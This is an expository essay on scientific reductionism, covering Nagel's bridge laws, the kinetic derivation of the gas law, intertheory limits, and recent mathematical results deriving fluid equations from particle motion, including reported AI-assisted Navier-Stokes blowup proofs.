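# Reductionism in the philosophy of science: the case for it, its loose ends, and the strongest objections

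## What does reductionism claim?

Reductionism is the view that lower-level processes determine and explain what the higher-level sciences describe. Reductionists hold that the facts of chemistry, biology, psychology and economics come from the behaviour of smaller parts and, ultimately, from physics. In a standard example, the heat in a cup of tea is the energy of its moving molecules. The word "reduction" comes from the Latin *reducere*, "to bring back", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains that the philosophical use keeps this sense. Reducing heat to molecular energy brings it back to something more basic.

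Philosophers have argued for about a century over what reduction is. Much of the disagreement over whether reductionism is true arises because its defenders and critics use the name for different claims.

### Three claims under one name

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism in Biology* (2008) distinguishes three kinds of reductionism. *Ontological reductionism* is the claim that higher-level things and properties are nothing over and above lower-level ones. *Explanatory reductionism* is the claim that lower-level facts and laws can, at least in principle, explain higher-level facts. *Methodological reductionism* is the policy of studying a system by taking it apart.

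According to the ontological claim, a headache is nothing more than certain events in the nerves, blood vessels and brain. According to the explanatory claim, a full enough account of those events would explain why the headache came on and why aspirin ended it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose 1961 account of reduction shaped most later ones, used the same example. He held that once researchers know the detailed physical, chemical and physiological conditions under which headaches occur, they have an explanation of headaches. Under the methodological policy, researchers should look at cells and molecules first.

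A neurologist can accept only the ontological claim. She may believe that every headache is a brain event but doubt that headaches have enough in common at the level of neurons for one cellular account to cover them all. She may also learn more from her patients' sleep diaries than from tissue samples. A dualist, who thinks that minds are something additional to matter, can follow the methodological policy fully while denying the ontological claim. He can spend his career on the molecular biology of pain because he thinks that brain events cause the feeling. It is harder to find someone who accepts the explanatory claim in full and rejects the ontological one, because if facts about the brain explained everything about headaches, something additional to matter would have little left to explain.

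The three also differ in how many people accept them. Most philosophers and biologists now hold the ontological claim in a modest form, in which each particular biological process is some particular physical and chemical process. A stronger form is more disputed. It matches kinds with kinds, so that headaches in general would be one kind of brain process. The methodological policy has serious critics. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, argued that researchers who only ever take things apart systematically overlook relevant features. But the explanatory claim has caused the most argument. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1999) splits it into two claims, that a lower-level science can explain every single occurrence that a higher-level science can, and that lower-level laws can explain every higher-level law. "Can" here means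 "can in principle", since nobody supposes that today's physicists could give these explanations.

### The ladder of levels

The modern debate began in the early 1930s, when Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap, members of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, argued that scientists should be able to express every meaningful empirical statement in one common language. Their motives were partly practical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reductionism*, Neurath complained that psychologists used so many different terms that it was hard to tell whether they were discussing the same subject. He also feared that specialists who could not understand one another's work would leave gaps between their theories or contradict each other without noticing. Meanwhile, Vienna's scientists were scattering across Europe and beyond for political reasons. Any public language with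 a wide enough reach would have served, though Carnap favoured plain talk of objects in space and time. Neither man required every science to reduce to physics.

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam asked whether the laws of all the sciences might come from the laws of one. They divided nature into six levels, from lowest to highest: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular organisms, and the societies those organisms form.

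Everything above the lowest level must break down into things from the level below, and nothing may have a part from a higher level. A science "micro-reduces" a higher-level science when it deals with the parts of that science's objects and explains everything observed that the higher-level science explains, at least as systematically. If neurons explain psychological laws, biochemistry explains neurons and atomic physics explains biochemistry, then psychology has been reduced to physics, even though nobody has derived one directly from the other. Oppenheim and Putnam thought it would be absurd and "hopelessly impractical" to derive one person's behaviour directly from elementary particles.

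They also saw that the idea could easily become trivial. Suppose someone invents a property, "Tran", which an atom has whenever it belongs to a transparent substance, and then explains why water is transparent by pointing out that its atoms are all Tran. The derivation is valid but explains nothing. To prevent this, Oppenheim and Putnam allowed each level only the theoretical terms that scientists already used there, such as position, mass-energy and charge for particles. With the vocabulary fixed, whether one science reduces to another becomes an empirical question. Chemistry, for instance, might fail to reduce to a theory of atoms that left out their electrical properties. Physicists could fix that by adding the missing properties to the list. They would have no such easy fix if living things turned out to depend on attributes that play no part in anything lifeless. Oppenheim and Putnam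 knew of no credible theory of that sort, and they proposed the unity of science as a working hypothesis.

Philosophers call every science other than fundamental physics, such as geology, biology or economics, a *special science*. On the ladder, each should have its own rung, but cognitive neuroscientists work on several at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) points out that blood contains water and vitamins directly, with no cells in between. In *Our World Isn't Organized into Levels*, Angela Potochnik argues that a sodium ion has no fixed distance from the top of the ladder, because it can be part of an elephant or part of a glass of salt water. Size and speed give different orderings too. The solder in one joint of an old water pipe creeps slowly, while the whole network, which is vastly larger, can fail in a moment.

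Carl Craver and William Bechtel, philosophers of neuroscience, offer a more modest notion, in which levels exist only within a particular mechanism. A rat's memory for places has four: the rat's performance in a maze, the map its hippocampus forms, the strengthening of connections between cells, and the receptor molecules that make the strengthening possible. Protein folding has a quite different set. Potochnik correctly objects that levels of this kind give no way to compare one mechanism with another, but reductionists don't need that comparison. They need wholes, parts and some account of how the parts produce what the whole does, and they can look for these case by case. "Higher level" and "lower level" then refer to two descriptions of the same system, one by its larger-scale features and the other by its components.

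### Why supervenience is weaker than reduction

The relation between parts and wholes does not settle what "nothing over and above" means. J. J. C. Smart did much to popularize the phrase in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), where he argued that sensations are nothing over and above brain processes. Smart gave up the Vienna Circle's hope of translation. A peasant who has never heard of neurons can report an ache, just as he can report lightning without knowing about electricity. Lightning is still an electric discharge, and the two descriptions refer to the same thing. Smart's main motive was Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more kinds of thing than one needs. Everything else in nature seemed to him to be an arrangement of physical constituents, and he found it unbelievable that sensations should be the sole exception, connected to the rest of science by special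 laws of their own.

Smart's view is a form of *physicalism*, the view that everything, minds included, is physical or fully fixed by the physical. Physicalism and reductionism often go together, but neither requires the other. In the eighteenth century, Bishop Berkeley reduced tables and chairs to ideas in minds and denied that matter existed, so he was a reductionist but not a physicalist. Many philosophers today are physicalists but deny that psychology or economics will ever reduce to physics.

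Many of these non-reductive physicalists state their view using the concept of *supervenience*. A set of facts A supervenes on a set B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The philosopher David Lewis illustrated the idea with a picture printed in dots, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) uses to explain physicalism. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots and gaps, and no two pictures can differ in symmetry unless their dots differ somewhere. Physicalists hold that biological, mental and social facts supervene on physical facts in the same way that the picture's patterns supervene on its dots.

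Reductionists have to choose the base with care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a hypothetical forger who copies an El Greco molecule for molecule. The copy must share the original's colours and shapes, which supervene on the molecules in the canvas. But it is not an El Greco, because that depends on who painted it. Facts about money, law and perhaps some states of mind likewise depend on the wider world as well as on the object itself.

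Reduction requires supervenience. If headaches are nothing but brain events, two people with exactly the same brain events cannot differ in their headaches. But supervenience does not guarantee reduction. According to the Wiedemann-Franz law, two metals at the same temperature that conduct electricity equally well also conduct heat equally well, and vice versa, so each property supervenes on the other. But physicists do not reduce either property to the other, because the atomic make-up of metals explains both.

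"Cannot" also comes in different strengths. A dualist can agree that, given the laws of nature, two people with identical brains never differ in mind, but hold that some of those laws are extra ones linking brains to minds. The emergentist C. D. Broad held a similar view in the 1920s about certain properties of complex objects. His view is the classic example of *strong emergence*, in which higher-level properties or powers do not follow, even in principle, from lower-level facts and laws. In *weak emergence*, novel higher-level behaviour does follow from them but is hard or impossible to foresee without working it through. A reductionist can accept weak emergence but must reject strong emergence, while supervenience by law of nature is compatible with both.

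A stronger "cannot" does not close the gap either. Two plus two necessarily makes four, so that fact cannot differ at all, and therefore cannot differ without a difference in the colour of somebody's T-shirt. By the definition, arithmetic therefore supervenes on T-shirt colour. Karen Bennett (2025), who gives this example in *Supervenience*, concludes that supervenience describes a pattern and leaves open what produces it.

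In more technical terms, Jeremy Butterfield's *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* treats reduction as deduction with the help of definitions, and supervenience as a weaker relation that allows those definitions to be infinitely long. Every possible headache might match some arrangement of particles, but if the list of arrangements never ends, nobody can write it down and derive anything from it. How much the two notions differ depends on the theories involved. Neil Dewar (2019), in *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation*, starts from Christian List's argument that supervenience can hold without reduction, and shows that for theories in propositional logic, supervenience implies reducibility if it meets certain mathematical constraints.

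### Keeping and eliminating

When physicists explained optics using Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, they concluded that light is electromagnetic waves, not that light doesn't exist. By contrast, when chemists replaced the phlogiston theory of burning with the oxygen theory, they concluded that phlogiston, the substance supposed to explain burning, doesn't exist. People likewise stopped believing in the demons they had once blamed for mental illness.

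Some philosophers count both outcomes as reduction, but the usual sense covers only the first, in which the reduced thing is as real as whatever it reduces to. If thoughts are brain states and brain states are real, thoughts are real. The two outcomes are ends of a continuum, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a thing's place on it depends on how much of the old theory survives. Most of chemistry survived the development of atomic physics. The philosophers of neuroscience Paul and Patricia Churchland doubt that as much of our ordinary psychology will survive.

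So a reductionist can accept that headaches, cells and money are real, and that physics is not the best language for every question. A historian who wants to know why a treaty failed has no use for particle positions. Smart observed that sentences about nations do not translate into sentences about citizens, even though nations are nothing over and above their citizens. And since the explanatory claim concerns what is possible in principle, a reductionist need not think that anyone will ever carry out the derivations.

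### The version at stake

Reductionism is a strong thesis that combines an ontological claim with an explanatory one. The ontological claim is that higher-level things are nothing over and above lower-level things in their arrangements. The explanatory claim is that the lower-level facts and laws, with physics at the bottom, are enough in principle to explain what the higher-level things do. The methodological policy of studying things by taking them apart is separate, since dissecting organisms might be a poor way to study a forest even if the forest is nothing but molecules.

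The main objections challenge different parts of this thesis. *Multiple realisability*, the possibility that many different lower-level arrangements produce the same higher-level property, threatens the explanation of higher-level laws but not the ontological claim. A confirmed case of strong emergence would refute the explanatory claim. Consciousness threatens both claims, because it is unclear why any arrangement of matter should come with experience. Quantum theory raises a doubt about the lowest level, where physicists still disagree about what happens in a measurement.

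## What does it take to reduce one theory to another?

We can judge reductionism's explanatory claim only if we know what it takes for one theory to explain another. Most later work on this question starts from Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel described a reduction as the explanation of one theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by another theory, usually one developed for a different subject. By "explanation" he meant deduction. For example, physicists reduce the science of heat to mechanics if they can deduce the laws of heat from the laws of mechanics, as they would deduce a theorem from axioms.

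### Nagel's two conditions

In the easy cases, both theories use the same vocabulary. Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics both use distance, time and acceleration, so nobody has to translate between them. Reducing thermodynamics, the science of heat, to mechanics is harder because its laws contain the term "temperature", which is absent from Newton's laws of motion. Apart from some trivial exceptions that Nagel discussed, a term can appear in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it appears in the premises. An example of an exception is that "gas molecules obey Newton's laws" entails "gas molecules obey Newton's laws or temperature rises with pressure". But it also entails the same sentence with "falls" in place of "rises", so we learn nothing about temperature from the inference.

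Nagel therefore set two formal conditions. *Connectability* requires assumptions that connect each missing term, such as "temperature", with terms that the reducing theory already has. *Derivability* requires all the laws of the reduced theory to follow from the reducing theory together with those assumptions, which philosophers now call *bridge laws*.

These conditions alone are too easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every theory follows from itself and from any self-contradictory theory, so both cases would count as reductions. Nagel added non-formal conditions that exclude them. The reducing theory needs evidence of its own, and the derivation should do more than recover one known law. Nagel suspected that physicists would have been unimpressed if the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, had yielded only one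 gas law. In fact, it also led them to new laws, helped them correct old ones that held only under narrow conditions, and connected the behaviour of gases with that of liquids and solids.

Whether a reduction succeeds can also change with time. Anderson's *The Reduction of Theories* summarises Nagel's view that thermodynamics reduces to nineteenth-century mechanics but not to eighteenth-century mechanics. A failed reduction may therefore mean only that one of the two theories is immature.

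### The gas law, line by line

Nagel's main example is the Boyle-Charles law, or ideal gas law. In modern notation it is pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Marko Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, works through its derivation from mechanics, which has six steps once the collisions against the wall are filled in.

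1. **Added assumption.** The gas consists of a very large number N of tiny particles, each of mass m, which bounce off the walls and one another without losing energy. Newton's laws do not require gases to be like this.
2. **Physics.** Suppose the box has length L. A particle that hits the end wall at speed v_x bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mv_x. It returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v_x. By Newton's laws, the average force it exerts on the wall is the first quantity divided by the second, or mv_x²/L. Dividing by the area of the wall and adding up all the particles gives p = (Nm/V) × (the mean of v_x²).
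3. **Added assumption.** The particles have no preferred direction of motion. The mean of v_x² is therefore one third of the mean of v², where v is a particle's full speed.
4. **Physics.** A particle's kinetic energy is ½mv². If E is the mean kinetic energy per particle, the result so far becomes pV = (2/3)NE.
5. **Bridge law.** E = (3/2)kT.
6. **Deduction.** Putting the bridge law into the result of step 4 gives pV = NkT.

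At 300 kelvin, or about 27°C, the bridge law implies that the mean kinetic energy of a molecule is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One mole of gas contains about 6.02 × 10²³ molecules, so their total kinetic energy is about 3,740 joules. The value of pV is two thirds of that, or about 2,494 joules. At normal atmospheric pressure, the gas should fill about 24.6 litres, as a mole of a nearly ideal gas does.

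Temperature does not appear until step 5. A physicist who stopped at step 4 would know how pressure depends on the energy of the molecules, but could not say how heating the gas changes the pressure. Nagel introduced the bridge law by setting the two equations side by side and asking what would make them match. This is a reasonable way to discover a bridge law, but the match is a poor reason to believe it, since anyone free to choose the bridge law can make many equations match. Support has to come from elsewhere, for example from other laws of heat that follow with the help of the same bridge law.

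The deduction does not show which theory is more basic, either. Kuipers (1982) observed that it also works in reverse, since the kinetic result of step 4 can be derived from the gas law and the bridge law. This is a reduction of the gas law to mechanics because mechanics applies more widely. The same laws of motion also describe planets and pendulums, which the gas law does not cover.

### When the old theory is false

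Derivability is a problem even when the two theories share a vocabulary. According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground accelerates at a constant rate. According to Newton's theory, its acceleration grows as it falls, because gravity is stronger closer to the centre of the Earth. Over a fall of 100 metres, the acceleration grows by about 3 parts in 100,000. A ball dropped from that height in a vacuum takes about 4.5 seconds to land. Someone who used Galileo's law with the acceleration at ground level would predict the landing about 0.00006 seconds too early.

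The difference between Galileo's law and Newton's theory is negligible for practical purposes, but it matters for Nagel's model because a valid deduction from true premises cannot have a false conclusion. If Newton's theory is true, Galileo's law is slightly false and so cannot be deduced from it. Paul Feyerabend and other critics raised this objection in the 1960s. It applies widely, since most of the theories that physicists say they have reduced are slightly wrong. Nagel replied in 1970 that approximations could count among the added assumptions.

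John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had already proposed a looser standard in 1956, which requires only that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained, and do so more systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* describes this as too weak, because even the discarded phlogiston theory would then reduce to the oxygen theory. The standard also requires no link between the content of the two theories, and without one, scientists cannot use the new theory to explain why the old one worked or to decide when the old one is still safe to use.

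Kenneth Schaffner's 1967 repair keeps the deduction, but scientists now deduce a corrected version of the old theory and compare it with the original. For example, they can derive from Newton's theory a law of fall in which the acceleration rises very slightly as the object falls. Schaffner required the corrected theory to resemble the original closely, to predict more accurately in almost all cases, and to explain why the original was wrong yet worked so well. In his main example, from optics, the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism to modify Fresnel's older laws about how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. The modified laws give almost the same predictions.

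Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defended a developed form of this idea, the generalised Nagel-Schaffner model. They held that the supposed difficulties of Nagel's account either disappear on inspection or are real philosophical questions that do not refute it. As Tešić sets it out, the model has three steps:

1. Add boundary conditions and auxiliary assumptions to the reducing theory, and derive a special version of it.
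2. Use bridge laws to replace the terms of this special version with terms of the reduced theory. The result is a corrected version of the reduced theory.
3. Show that the corrected version is strongly analogous to the original.

In the gas example, the special version is pV = (2/3)NE, and the bridge law turns it into pV = NkT. That is exactly the law physicists wanted, so they have nothing left to do in step 3. The Galileo example needs no bridge law, but whether the reduction succeeds depends on whether the corrected law is close enough to the original.

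Dizadji-Bahmani and his colleagues also require that the auxiliary assumptions not entail the reduced theory by themselves and that they use concepts belonging to the reducing theory. Critics complain that "strongly analogous" is vague. The three philosophers answer that the corrected theory must keep all the essential terms of the original and fit the evidence at least as well. This still sets no limit on how much the two theories may differ. In practice the vagueness does reductionism little harm, because physicists can usually calculate the size of the discrepancy and say where it begins to matter.

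### Limits and approximations

Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that no single model covers every reduction in physics. Nagel's model suits thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, which describe the same systems at different levels, with statistical mechanics explaining heat by the average behaviour of molecules. Einstein's special relativity, by contrast, replaced Newton's mechanics. Here physicists recover the old theory by taking a limit or making an approximation, mainly to justify its continued use. They say that relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds, whereas philosophers use the verb the other way round and say that Newton's mechanics reduces to relativity.

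The standard example uses the Lorentz factor, γ. In Newton's mechanics the momentum of a body is mv. In special relativity it is γmv, where

γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

and c is the speed of light. When v is small compared with c, every term after the 1 is tiny and the two theories nearly agree. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, and for that speed γ exceeds 1 by about 5 parts in a billion. At half the speed of light γ is about 1.155, and Newton's formula gives a momentum that is about 13 per cent too low. The same series shows where Newtonian kinetic energy comes from. The relativistic energy of a body is γmc², and multiplying the series by mc² gives mc² + ½mv² and then smaller terms. The second term is the familiar Newtonian formula.

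Nickles required that the mathematical operations make physical sense, which is harder to achieve than it looks. Joshua Rosaler, in *Local Reduction in Physics*, points out that if c stays fixed, as it does in nature, the literal limit of relativity as v/c goes to zero is a theory in which nothing moves. In practice, physicists keep the first term or two of the series. Rosaler's *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation* finds a similar problem with the common textbook description of classical mechanics as what remains of quantum mechanics when Planck's constant goes to zero. Taking that limit in the Schrödinger equation, which governs how quantum states change, gives a meaningless equation with zero on one side. Other limits are singular, meaning that behaviour at the limit differs in kind from behaviour on the way to it, and philosophers dispute whether these defeat reduction.

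So taking a limit is one tool among several, and it does not guarantee a reduction. Nickles himself thought that limits could be used with Schaffner's model to make precise how the corrected theory resembles the original.

### One system at a time

Nagel and Nickles both wrote as though one derivation could connect two whole theories. Sometimes it can, as when physicists use a single argument to derive Kepler's laws of planetary motion from Newton's theory of gravity for any planet. But Rosaler argues that many of the reductions physicists believe in cannot work this way.

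When a block bounces on a spring, a force pulls it back towards the centre of its motion in proportion to its distance from that point. The same is true of an electric charge sliding back and forth through a narrow tunnel in a uniformly charged ball. If the masses and the strengths of the forces are equal and friction is negligible, classical physicists describe both systems with the same equation, but the quantum descriptions have little in common. For the charge, physicists can put the classical formula for the electrical energy directly into the Schrödinger equation. For the block, they have to explain the smooth pull of the spring from the behaviour of its atoms, among which the forces vary wildly over tiny distances. They therefore need a separate derivation of the classical equation for each system, and each derivation depends on details of that system that the general laws leave open.

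Rosaler therefore says that one theory reduces to another if, for every real system that the higher-level theory describes well, the lower-level theory has a model that describes the same features at least as accurately. This condition is weaker than requiring a single derivation of one theory from the other, but it is far from trivial. Philosophers such as Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré deny that it holds between classical and quantum mechanics. Rosaler admits that separate derivations for each system do not explain why such different systems obey the same higher-level law. He treats that as a further question, which belongs with multiple realisability.

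Rosaler also concludes that whether one theory reduces to another is partly an empirical question. If Newton's laws held exactly at every speed, the algebra of the Lorentz factor would be the same, and relativity would still approximate Newton's mechanics for slow bodies. Yet Newton's mechanics would not reduce to relativity, because relativity would give wrong answers for fast bodies where Newton's mechanics gave right ones. To know that the reduction holds, physicists therefore had to find out by observation that Newton's mechanics fails where relativity implies it should. One might object that physicists can work out from relativity itself where Newton's mechanics fails. Rosaler replies that this assumes relativity is the more accurate theory wherever the two disagree, which is the point in question.

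This makes reductionism harder to prove than it seemed on the older picture. Because mathematics can't establish it in general and nobody will work through every spring, gas and cell, its defenders have to argue from the cases scientists have worked out to the many more they have not.

### Do bridge laws need explaining?

All but the loosest of these models rely on links between levels, and a critic can fairly ask where the links come from. Nagel considered three possible readings of the link between temperature and molecular energy. He rejected the view that it is true by the meaning of the words, because people who say that a glass of milk is at 10°C are not talking about molecules, and many of them know nothing about molecules. He thought the link could be either a stipulation or a factual hypothesis, depending on how physicists set out the theory. If the link is their only way of connecting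 molecular energy with measurements, they cannot test it, and it serves as a definition. If they can also work out the energy from other measurements, such as a gas's viscosity or how well it conducts heat, they can check whether the energy is proportional to temperature.

Nagel argued that physicists could not avoid the problem by redefining temperature as mean molecular energy. They would then derive an equation that looks like the gas law, but the original law concerned the temperature that thermometers measure. To derive that law, they would still need the factual claim that this temperature corresponds to mean molecular energy.

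If the link is factual, it may state an identity or only a correlation, and the difference matters greatly to reductionism. A correlation needs explaining. As long as people think of lightning and electric discharge as two things, they can sensibly ask why one always accompanies the other. Once they accept the identity, that question no longer arises, though they can still ask for the evidence. The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker argued along these lines that identities need no further explanation. The dualist's extra laws, which pair brain states with experiences, could serve as bridge laws for deriving all of psychology from neuroscience. That derivation would satisfy both of Nagel's formal conditions and still be compatible with dualism.

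The generalised Nagel-Schaffner model does not close this loophole. Tešić explains that its defenders let bridge laws state mere correlations because they regard consistency between theories and shared evidence as the main aims of reduction, and explanation as a welcome extra. This notion of reduction is legitimate for comparing theories, but it is not enough for reductionism.

A reductionist also can't settle the matter by asserting an identity, because observing that two things always go together supports a perfect correlation just as well. William Wimsatt advised scientists to treat apparent correlations as identities while working on a reduction, and Smart's appeal to Ockham's razor also favors identities. But these are reasons of method and simplicity, and a critic who thinks the reduction leaves something out will want to see how the lower level produces what the higher-level term describes.

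Sticker (2026), in *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation*, argues that a bridge law is hard to justify whether or not it belongs to one of the two theories it connects. If it belongs to neither, "the reduction has an unexplained middle term". If scientists assign it to one of them, that theory lacks the means to justify it. He concludes that a link between levels requires a third body of theory, which specifies, among other things, which molecular arrangements count as the same in thermodynamics. He argues that Newton's laws do not determine this. A reductionist can accept this in the case of the gas with little harm to their position. The molecules have a definite mean energy whether or not anyone keeps track of it, so the choice of which arrangements to count as the same adds nothing to the facts about the gas. Sticker's argument is stronger where the link requires an extra assumption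 about how the molecules behave, as Boltzmann's account of why entropy increases did.

Jaegwon Kim, building on work by David Lewis, favoured *functional reduction*, a method that tries to explain the bridge law. One first defines the higher-level property by its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it does. One then looks for the lower-level property that fills that role. If the search succeeds, the link between the two properties follows from the definition and the discovery, and no unexplained law is needed to connect them.

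Temperature shows how this works. Part of its role is that two bodies in contact exchange heat until their temperatures are equal. Tešić, following the physicist Richard Feynman, describes two gases in a container with a frictionless piston between them. The piston moves until the pressures on its two sides match, and then keeps jiggling as individual molecules hit it. If the molecules on one side have more energy on average, the jiggling piston passes energy from them to the molecules on the other side until the mean kinetic energies are equal. Mean kinetic energy therefore plays the role in a gas that temperature plays in thermodynamics. The rest of the bridge law, the factor (3/2)k, reflects the scale people chose for measuring temperature. So the bridge law is not mysterious, since it combines a discovery about molecules with a convention about units.

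Functional reduction leaves open what the higher-level property is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers identify it with whatever fills the functional role, while others identify it with the property of having that role filled. The first view fits reductionism better, because on the second the higher-level property is distinct from any particular filler. Different things may also fill the same role in different systems. Kim responded by reducing locally, identifying pain with one filler in humans, another in lizards and a third in octopuses.

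The method also requires the causal role to capture everything the higher-level term describes, a requirement that laboratory work cannot remove. Temperature plausibly meets it, because once someone has explained how a hot body warms its surroundings, expands mercury and raises the pressure of a gas, it is hard to say what else there is to explain. It is much less clear whether pain meets the requirement.

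## How much of physics and chemistry has been derived from lower levels?

Physicists and chemists have derived much more from lower levels than the gas law, but their derivations differ in strength. In a rigorous proof, every step follows logically from the assumptions, though most such proofs so far concern idealised systems. Numerical computations concern real systems, but a computer solves the lower-level equations only approximately, and researchers estimate the error. Most computations also need measured numbers. The mass of the electron belongs to the lower level, because it is measured on electrons. But if chemists adjust a number until their answers match known molecules, they are using some of the higher-level facts they meant to derive.

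### Fluids from colliding spheres

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert drew up a list of 23 problems for the new century. The sixth was to give physics axioms like those of geometry. Physicists were still debating what heat is and how molecules are structured, according to Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math Opens Up the Secrets* (2025). Engineers treat fluids such as air and water as continuous substances with a density and a velocity at every point. As part of the sixth problem, Hilbert wanted a proof that the laws of such substances follow from the motion of atoms, and he suggested building on Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases.

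Deng, Hani and Ma gave such a proof in *Hilbert's Sixth Problem* (2025). Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026 for his work on partial differential equations, the type of equation that describes fluids.

The three mathematicians start with N identical hard spheres of diameter ε in a box whose opposite faces are joined, so a sphere that leaves through one side comes back in through the other. The spheres move in straight lines until they collide, and the collisions conserve energy. The proof then takes two limits of this system.

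In the first limit, N grows and ε shrinks while Nε² keeps a fixed value α, which sets how often the spheres collide. (This is the three-dimensional case.) If the spheres become ten times narrower, there must be a hundred times as many. Their total volume is proportional to Nε³, so it falls tenfold, and in the limit they take up none of the box. This is why the result applies only to dilute gases. The limit yields Boltzmann's equation for n, the density of particles with a given position x and velocity v at time t:

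∂n/∂t + v·∇n = αQ(n, n)

The left side describes free flight. Q adds the collisions that give a particle velocity v and subtracts those that change a particle's velocity from v to something else.

In the second limit, α goes to infinity, so the distance a particle travels between collisions shrinks to zero. The collisions push the velocities near each point towards a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the local density, average velocity and temperature. These three quantities obey the equations of fluid mechanics. The proof yields the compressible Euler equations, which describe a gas without viscosity, and, for a gas close to equilibrium, the incompressible Navier-Stokes-Fourier equations, which include viscosity and heat flow.

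Oscar Lanford had proved the first step in 1975, but only for very short times. Those times are too short for the second limit, because the number of collisions during any fixed stretch of the fluid's motion grows with α. Deng and colleagues prove the first step for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a well-behaved solution, which near equilibrium is forever.

### One-way equations from two-way collisions

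Newton's laws allow a collision between two spheres to happen equally well in reverse. Under Boltzmann's equation, however, entropy can rise but never fall. To derive the equation, Boltzmann assumed that two particles about to collide are statistically independent, so that knowing the velocity of one gives no information about the velocity of the other. Critics could object that he was assuming the direction of time at every collision rather than deriving it from Newton's laws.

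Deng and colleagues assume independence only at the start, when they draw each sphere's position and velocity separately from the same distribution, except that spheres may not overlap. They prove that small groups of spheres stay almost independent afterwards, with an error that vanishes as ε goes to zero.

Suppose someone reversed the velocity of every particle in the gas after a while. By Newton's laws, the gas would return to its starting state, and its entropy would fall. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reversed gas doesn't meet the starting condition. Its particles are on course to undo their earlier collisions, and independently chosen particles would almost never be arranged that way. The irreversibility therefore comes from the laws of motion together with a condition on the initial state. Reductionists can accept this, since their explanatory claim appeals to lower-level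 facts as well as laws. They still have to explain why real gases so regularly start in such states.

### How far the proof reaches

Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics but denies that it solves Hilbert's problem. His first objection, which is correct, is that the proof covers only dilute gases. The molecules of the air in a room fill less than a thousandth of the space, whereas those in a glass of water are packed closely together and attract one another. The proof does not explain why water also obeys the Navier-Stokes equations, and it does not cover phase transitions such as boiling, which philosophers often discuss as examples of emergence.

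Gao's second objection is that Boltzmann's equation depends on independence, which fails in a dense fluid. It does fail there, but the gas in the proof is never dense. Either the spheres shrink to zero size before α grows, or α grows so slowly that the volume they fill still goes to zero. Deng and colleagues prove that independence persists under these conditions, whereas Gao writes as if they had assumed it.

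Another weakness of the proof is that its result holds in the limit but is not guaranteed for a real roomful of air. The theorem requires α to be much smaller than the square root of log|log ε|. For a cubic metre of air, ε is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the width of the box, so that square root is about 1.8, but α is about 3 million. For real gases, physicists rely on less rigorous calculations, some of which are extremely accurate. Metrologists, for instance, calibrate instruments with a value for the viscosity of helium that physicists computed from the quantum mechanics of pairs of helium atoms.

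### When the fluid equations break down

The incompressible Navier-Stokes equations, for a fluid of density 1, are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, and the second means that nothing can compress the fluid. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, or "blow up". In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a prize of a million dollars.

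In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a flow that blows up. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took the agents about 88 hours, and a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, took another 17.

The official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B state that every smooth starting flow stays smooth without an outside force, either in infinite space (A) or in a repeating box (B). Versions C and D state that in those same settings, some smooth starting flow breaks down under some smooth force. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* contains a proof of C and D. For every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force that takes a fluid from rest to unbounded speed in finite time, while its total kinetic energy stays bounded.

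This left open whether a fluid could blow up without a push from outside. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had proved, with heavy use of AI, that it can. A week later, Lei and Ren (2026) gave a shorter proof of the September result in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. They also showed that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start.

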